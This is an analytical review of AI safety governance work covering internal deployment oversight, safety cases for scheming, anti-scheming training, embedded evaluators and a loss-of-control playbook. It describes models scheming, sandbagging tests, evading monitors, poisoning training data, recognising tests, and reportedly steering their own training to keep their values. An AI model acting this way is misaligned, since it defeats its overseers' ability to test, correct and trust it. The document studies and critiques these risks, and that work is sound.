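An AI company could likewise have to declare who will use a new model, for what and for how long. But the chemical rule depends on quantities and headcounts, which mean much less for software. A company can copy a model at almost no cost, and one employee can direct many agents. Unlike a chemical, a model can also become more dangerous during the test if staff give it new tools or permissions, and a scheming model might behave well because it is being tested.

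The choice of examples also favours the paper's conclusion. Most are cases where regulators already oversee a product before sale, so they show that such oversight is possible but not how common it is. Test marketing involves outside customers, so it is more like a limited preview than internal deployment. A closer match to internal deployment is small-scale research on a new chemical, where the manufacturer assesses the health risks itself and warns the people exposed, without notifying the EPA.

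The rules for dangerous pathogens are much stricter. A US laboratory must register with the government and submit security, biosafety and incident-response plans before it may possess Ebola virus. Whether internal AI systems should get the lighter or the stricter treatment depends on how dangerous they are, which the comparison does not show.

### The five recommendations

*AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends that AI companies:

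- extend their frontier safety policies to internal deployment, with tests for scheming before staff use a system
- write internal usage policies that set out who may use a system and for what
- adopt oversight frameworks that set out who makes decisions and how the company enforces them
- share selected information with staff and government ("targeted transparency")
- prepare disaster resilience plans with governments

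Two bodies would carry this out. The Internal Deployment Team would consist of technical and governance staff, and the Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would make the final decisions. The authors see advantages in filling the board with independent outsiders.

Suppose a company has trained a model that can do most of a research engineer's job. Before anyone uses it for ordinary work, the team tests it for dangerous capabilities, scheming, and the ability to evade the company's controls. Outside experts take part under confidentiality agreements and can read the model's written reasoning.

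Suppose the tests show that the model can hide what it is doing. This crosses a threshold in the company's safety policy, so the team applies the safeguards the company has committed to. The team might cap the share of critical code the model can write on its own, require review of that code, keep logs, and separate the model from parts of the network. If the results were bad enough, the company would not deploy the model at all.

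The tests can be dangerous, as the Hugging Face incident showed, and the team would run them before the board had considered the model. The authors mention METR's suggestion of testing models earlier, during training, but their procedure has no approval step for the tests. Requiring containment and monitoring from the start would be safer.

Testing also takes time and money, and the authors do not estimate how much. They try to limit the burden by requiring safeguards only when a model crosses a threshold, but the team still has to run the tests to find out whether it has. According to the system card Pistillo quotes, Anthropic deployed several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 internally during late training. Pistillo also cites METR's estimate that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average in early 2026. A two-week review would use about a quarter of that lead. A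 workable version would probably let the board approve a series of similar snapshots together and require a new review when capabilities or permissions change substantially.

The team next sends the board a report on the tests and safeguards, along with a system card describing what the model can do. The board may ask for more tests. If it approves the model, it writes the usage policy. Security researchers with clearance might get full access, while product and sales staff get limited access or none. The policy also covers AI agents that use the model. The team switches on access only after the board has written this policy. The board continues to review how people use the model, with help from software that flags unusual activity and locks out users who break the rules.

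The company might overrule or dismiss the board. The authors acknowledge this in a footnote that refers to OpenAI's previous board, which removed the chief executive in 2023. He returned within days. They do not say how to protect the new board, and the team that controls access would consist of company employees. They suggest that government officials could sit on the board once systems become important to national security. This would make the board harder for the company to ignore, but it could also leave a powerful system in the hands of a few executives and officials, which is uncomfortably close to the authors' own scenario about concentration of power.

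After approval, staff with access would receive the system card and the usage policy. If the model matters for national security, a chosen government agency would also receive the test results, details of the safeguards and possibly a safety case. The agency could veto some decisions in high-stakes situations. It would also hold the disaster resilience plan, which sets out who will contain an incident and how. Any event that invalidates the safety case or weakens one of its claims would trigger the plan.

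The public would get at most an outline of these arrangements, because detailed accounts of a model's abilities might well encourage a race between companies, which the authors want to avoid. But if outsiders know almost nothing, they cannot tell whether the board is doing its job or whether the agency has become too close to the company. Publishing the number of models reviewed, the board's decisions and any overrulings would reveal few technical secrets.

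Companies would adopt all of these measures voluntarily. Stix and her co-authors call their approach "flexible and non-invasive" and leave government intervention out of scope. They hope governments will reward cooperation with energy, security assistance or faster permits, which could appeal to companies short of electricity. By their account of competition, though, the companies most eager to automate AI research would have the most to lose by slowing down. A government that had invested in a project might also be reluctant to stop it.

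### Later rules and company practice

Since 2025, companies and lawmakers have mostly taken up the idea of assessing the risks of internal use. None of the rules below appears to require an independent board to approve that use.

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI R&D as a source of systemic risk. Signatories agree to report how they have used a model in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models, and to continue developing or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. These commitments are close to what Stix and her co-authors wanted from frontier safety policies. But the Code builds on the AI Act, so for the reasons above, it is unclear whether it applies to a model that never goes on sale.

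SB 53 is clearer about internal use, but its requirement to assess and manage risk leaves a company more discretion than the authors' procedure would. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, notes that SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code all require periodic private reports. These reports resemble targeted transparency because they give the authorities information that the public does not see.

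Some company policies cover internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* noted that OpenAI's 2025 policy already applied to significant agents deployed only internally, so the report did not prompt that provision. In their 2025 policies, Anthropic set a threshold at fully automating an entry-level, remote-only research job at the company, and Google DeepMind set one at automating any of its teams that improve AI capabilities. Meta's 2026 policy defines internal deployment much as Stix and her co-authors do. These commitments are useful, but OpenAI's policy did not prevent the Hugging Face incident, which happened more than a year after the company adopted it.

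Disclosure also tends to come later than Stix and her co-authors proposed. They wanted a system card ready when internal use began. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 describe internal use before release, but Anthropic published them at the public launch.

The US framework announced in 2026 has a similar problem. A June executive order called for voluntary government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This arrangement would not cover models that are never released. If companies still use their models internally for about two months before releasing them, the government would also have no access during roughly the first month of that use.

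The ICML paper examines in detail what companies should disclose, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* covers only in outline. It sorts the information into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance, and weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each. It covers both public system cards and private reports, so it leaves more room for public disclosure than Stix and her co-authors do. This approach seems better, because a detail that would help a rival may still be safe to give to a regulator, and much of the governance information could probably be public.

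There is little evidence that *AI Behind Closed Doors* caused any of these changes. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) links SB 53's duty to growing interest in the subject, without crediting that report. Apollo's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* says that the company's work on dangerous-capability evaluations has informed legislation on both sides of the Atlantic. It also lists internal deployment among the topics on which the company has briefed decision-makers, but does not claim that those briefings changed any rules.

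## Safety cases for scheming and plans for loss of control

Stix co-wrote *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) before she proposed that companies share safety cases with governments. The paper sketches how a developer could argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Mikita Balesni of Apollo led the paper, which has 16 authors.

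The developer first names the outcomes it needs to rule out, such as a model secretly corrupting the training of its successor. The authors then split the risk into three probabilities:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(AI can scheme) × P(AI will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

If any of the three is close to zero, so is the risk. The authors use the formula to organise arguments rather than to calculate anything, since they think current estimates would very likely be miscalibrated. They propose three main arguments:

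- **Scheming inability:** the model is not capable of scheming.
- **Harm inability:** the model could not cause serious harm by scheming, even without safeguards.
- **Harm control:** safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model tried to get around them.

A developer could also argue that the model would not scheme even if it could. "Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming" treats this argument only as supporting evidence, because researchers agreed little on how to show it.

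### A worked example

In the authors' hypothetical example, an AI company wants to use an agent that can do six to eight hours of a research engineer's work on its own. The agent will prepare training data for models that the company customises for business partners, such as one that turns invoices into spreadsheets. The agent could poison the data by replacing a few cryptocurrency addresses with its own, so that the finished model misdirects payments.

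To scheme, the agent has to realise that someone with different goals oversees it, and then play along, evade the oversight or try to change the overseer's goals. The authors distinguish reasoning of this kind that is visible in the model's output, reasoning that the model disguises, and reasoning that leaves no visible trace. Set out as claims, the attempt to show scheming inability looks roughly like this:

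| Claim | Evidence in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Top claim: the agent cannot scheme unnoticed in this job** | The claims below | Fails |
| It cannot reason visibly about scheming | It does well on most of the tests | Fails |
| It cannot disguise such reasoning | It shows a basic ability to do so | Doubtful |
| Staff would see any visible scheming | They will not always observe its reasoning | Fails |
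| The tests bring out its full ability | The company trains it on half of the tests and scores it on the other half | Assumed |

The harm inability argument also fails, because the agent succeeds about half the time when the company simulates the job and tells it to carry out the attack.

If the agent had instead done badly on every test, the safety case would rest mostly on the assumption that the tests bring out its full ability. A model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The company cannot rule this out by saying that the model is unable to scheme, because the tests are supposed to establish that. Training the model on half of the tests makes sandbagging harder, but only if the model cannot resist the training and the training examples show its best possible performance.

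The company would also have to assume that a model that cannot scheme is safe from this kind of failure, which is not always true. Someone could train a model to insert security flaws under certain conditions, even if the model could never have come up with the plan itself. The safety case would therefore need evidence that nobody had tampered with the training data.

Google DeepMind has since applied the inability argument to its Gemini models. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* describes tests of whether a model can work out its own circumstances and get around oversight. DeepMind argues that a model that fails these tests very likely cannot scheme successfully in deployment. The argument is reasonable for a weak model but stops working once a model passes. Balesni and colleagues expected inability arguments to become harder to make as models improved.

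### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can deceive people and recognise a test could appear harmless during the test and behave differently in use. This is the most serious objection to safety cases that depend on testing. It applies especially to tests of what a model is willing to do, because an aligned model and a careful schemer would both behave well in them.

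Developers can test willingness with honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. In the invoice example, the agent goes through 1,000 of them and behaves safely and honestly 99.9% of the time. Balesni and colleagues point out that a schemer might pass even if it cannot recognise a honeypot. It might decide that the opportunity is not worth the risk, or act on only one good opportunity in 10,000. The chance of catching such a model at least once would be

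1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

The company would need about 30,000 honeypots for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad action, but an agent that came across a million real opportunities would take about 100 of them. The 99.9% result is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it implies one bad action in 1,000 honeypots. The paper counts this result in favour of the safety case, but a company should probably find out what happened in that one case first.

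### Training models not to scheme

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint study in which OpenAI and Apollo tried to make models less willing to scheme. As a stand-in for scheming, they measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. They found these actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

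They then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. The rules forbid covert actions and require the model to report any violation, and to refuse a task and raise the problem if it cannot comply. Different researchers built the test environments separately from the training environments, to check that the models had learned more than how to handle familiar tasks. The 26 evaluations included more than 180 environments.

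The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, roughly a 30-fold reduction, though rare serious failures remained. On a separate test using conversations typical of ChatGPT use, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The tests use different methods, so the figures are not directly comparable, and OpenAI says it does not fully understand the gap.

One possible explanation is that the models could tell they were being tested. A model took more covert actions when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from its written reasoning, and fewer when they added such thoughts. The training against scheming also made the models more aware of being tested, as did ordinary training to improve their abilities. Some of the 30-fold reduction may therefore disappear in real use. The study shows that this kind of training can change behaviour in unfamiliar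 tests, but it cannot show how much of the change is real honesty.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the problem is getting harder. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that extensive reasoning about oversight can emerge naturally during frontier training, and that models appear more aligned when they reason this way. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites later joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards a model's successful attempts. As this training continues, models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions. Such a model might behave worse when it thinks nobody is grading it, even if it has no secret long-term plan.

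A few other examples look more like scheming. Apollo Research found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, sometimes considers how its actions during training will shape its later behaviour. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has tried to steer its training to preserve its values and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has sandbagged safety research.

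N8 Programs does not consider these full cases of scheming and notes that the motives often seem benign. GLM-5.3's apparent motive, for instance, was to avoid learning bad habits from dishonest shortcuts. This is somewhat reassuring about the models' values but less so for a safety case, because a model that secretly resists training for good reasons would also resist justified corrections from its developers. The GPT-6 Astra example is probably the most important of the three, because an inability argument has to rule out sandbagging.

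### Four claims

By May 2026 Apollo had changed its priorities, putting research into how scheming arises ahead of testing current models, because such tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Apollo Research says its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were degrading.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (October 2026) lists four claims that developers must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. The claims concern subversion, which Apollo defines more narrowly than scheming, as a model undermining the means used to align or control it or its successors. The right-hand column below gives the kind of evidence an outsider would probably need.

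| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Training did not create incentives for subversion | Training tasks, reward signals and versions of the model saved during training |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion | The model's full reasoning, and enough computing power for independent tests |
| The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment | Usage logs, alerts, and a record of what the monitors did not cover |
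| Developers would detect subversive reasoning | The monitors themselves, and tests of how easily a model can evade them |

Apollo now mostly asks whether a model *will* scheme, the part of the 2024 formula that Balesni and colleagues had thought too poorly understood to support a safety case. Apollo has not solved that problem. But arguing that a model is unable to scheme is less useful when the model can already reason about oversight, so developers probably have to address willingness.

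The claim about detecting subversive reasoning matters most, because if a model can hide its reasoning, clean test results and a lack of alerts from monitors are weak evidence of what it was trying to do. Even with readable reasoning, "never attempted" is a very strong claim, and a company can at most show that it looked carefully and found nothing. The claim about training depends less on the others, because an evaluator can inspect a reward signal without trusting the model.

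Even if all four claims are true, a model could still cause a disaster by mistake or by helping a malicious user. The claims are best seen as part of a safety case about scheming, alongside evidence that safeguards work.

### Why evaluators want to work inside companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. They could not see what the training had rewarded or what the model had done inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. It therefore calls for embedded evaluators, who are outside testers working inside an AI company with lasting access close to an employee's.

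Apollo would benefit from this arrangement, but others also think that outsiders see too little. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* says that Apollo, METR and the US government's own testing centre lack the time and access for rigorous tests. The UK AI Security Institute also had limited access when it tested four models for sabotage of safety research. It could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5 (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

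In September 2026, frontier AI companies promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI announced a first phase with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess the four claims. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms. For the first stage, Apollo gets selected models, including unreleased ones, along with relevant training data, records of changes to the training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they have flagged. It can also talk to OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from the reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

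Apollo may publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a model once tampered with a monitor and that nobody recorded it. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no other evidence, Apollo cannot publish the story. It can still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

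This right to explain the limits of the work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency", is probably the most valuable of the terms. Without it, readers might take a report based on selected records as a general endorsement. But explaining the limits does not reveal what the missing evidence contained.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outsiders "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of evaluators but also concludes that it does not keep Altman's promise. This seems right, because an employee does not usually leave after four months, and evaluators who see only selected records depend on the company to select the right ones. Apollo's own title also describes the project as a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations.

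Apollo Research thinks evaluators need more than access. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions about frontier AI. A good test of the pilot would be whether an unfavourable finding leads OpenAI to delay or change something.

### Apollo's independence

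Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay it at market rates. It has four rules on conflicts of interest, according to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It does not accept:

- payment that depends on the outcome of its work
- separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate
- staff with a financial interest in an organisation taking part in its evaluation
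- work that would misrepresent its research

These rules are sensible and address the most obvious ways a company could buy a result. But an evaluator that hopes for another contract or continued access still has a reason to avoid upsetting the company, even if its current fee is fixed.

Apollo also sells Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents and blocks unwanted actions. The published rules do not mention product sales. Apollo could face a conflict of interest if it assessed the monitoring at a company that was a customer or might become one. Any company that sells monitoring tools also gains when people believe that AI agents need monitoring. None of this shows that Apollo's findings are wrong, and building monitors probably makes Apollo better at judging monitors.

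The anti-scheming study raises a different concern because Apollo both led the evaluations and built training environments for the method it was evaluating. The separate test environments partly address this, and both organisations were open about the method's weaknesses. Still, results from a group that didn't help develop the method would be more convincing.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest, observing cooling-off periods and resolving disputes. It would help if evaluators also published how much of their income comes from each company they assess. Funding through a government or an industry-wide pool would help more, because no single company could withdraw it.

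### The Loss of Control Playbook

Safety cases depend on knowing what a model can do or is inclined to do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) largely sets these questions aside because researchers understand them too poorly, and focuses on what people allow a system to do. Stix, its first author, wrote it with three colleagues at Apollo and later led the chapter on loss of control in the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

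The paper begins with the problem of defining loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice does not imply that loss of control is irreversible, whereas the International AI Safety Report describes it as having no clear path back. Other industries' use of the term was little help. In aviation it can refer to an aircraft leaving its flight path, and in the nuclear industry to a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

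They therefore placed 12 scenarios from the literature on a graph of severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). This led them to three degrees of loss of control:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. It falls below the economic threshold that the US government uses for national-level events.
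- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

These categories should help governments avoid treating every malfunction as a catastrophe. However, the paper uses economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence, so its graph cannot separate the two very well. The paper also leaves out human disempowerment as too uncertain. The scheme therefore has no clear place for a future in which people survive but permanently lose the ability to direct AI systems, even though many people would consider that the plainest case of losing control.

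The categories are also based on damage, which can be a poor guide to danger. The Hugging Face incident would probably count as a deviation because its immediate harm was limited, but it was still an important warning.

### Applying the Playbook

The Playbook's practical advice covers a system's deployment context (its task and surroundings), its affordances and its permissions. For example, a connection to a database is an affordance, and the right to read the database without changing it is a permission. The invoice agent from the 2024 paper shows how this advice could work.

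The company would start with the **deployment context**. The authors list AI research and development as a high-stakes setting, so preparing training data would qualify even though invoices sound harmless. The company would also trace how a failure could spread from the dataset to the customised model and then to the partner's payments.

Next, the company would ask whether the agent needs each of its **affordances**. In the original example, the agent can use the company's internal chat and code repositories. It probably needs neither to produce invoice data, so the company could remove its access to both. It does need to run code, and the authors advise considering everything this would make possible, which here includes creating a cryptocurrency wallet.

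The company would then limit the agent's **permissions** to the minimum the task requires. The agent might write to a holding area, where a person approves each dataset before anyone trains a model on it. This would slow the work down, and the authors accept that companies have to weigh the benefits of reduced oversight against the risks. They also warn that advanced systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. The company could send requests for more access to someone who does not work with the agent.

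These steps would remove many ways for the agent to cause harm, whether or not it can recognise a test. They would not remove the main danger in the example, because an agent whose job is to write training data can also poison it. The company would still need to check the data well enough to notice a few altered addresses, which again raises the question of whether its safeguards work.

### Can society stay prepared?

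Companies may also find it hard to keep these limits in place under economic and strategic pressure. Stix and her co-authors think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability" unless people manage that pressure carefully. In this state, AI systems have, or could get, everything they need to cause loss of control. Misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could then trigger it, so solving alignment would not be enough to prevent it.

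They consider it highly unlikely that society would avoid such a threat forever, though they give no numerical estimate. The conclusion depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of a serious event stayed at 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the cumulative chance would never exceed 2%. They are right that nobody can guarantee in advance that there will be no malfunctions, but that does not rule out a yearly risk that keeps falling.

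They propose keeping the state of vulnerability in "perennial suspension" through threat modelling, rules on acceptable uses, emergency plans, testing, control measures and monitoring. In practice, safeguards have to improve at least as fast as companies expand what their systems are allowed to do. The Playbook gives companies a useful way to limit that expansion, but it relies on them to withhold permissions that would make their systems more profitable.
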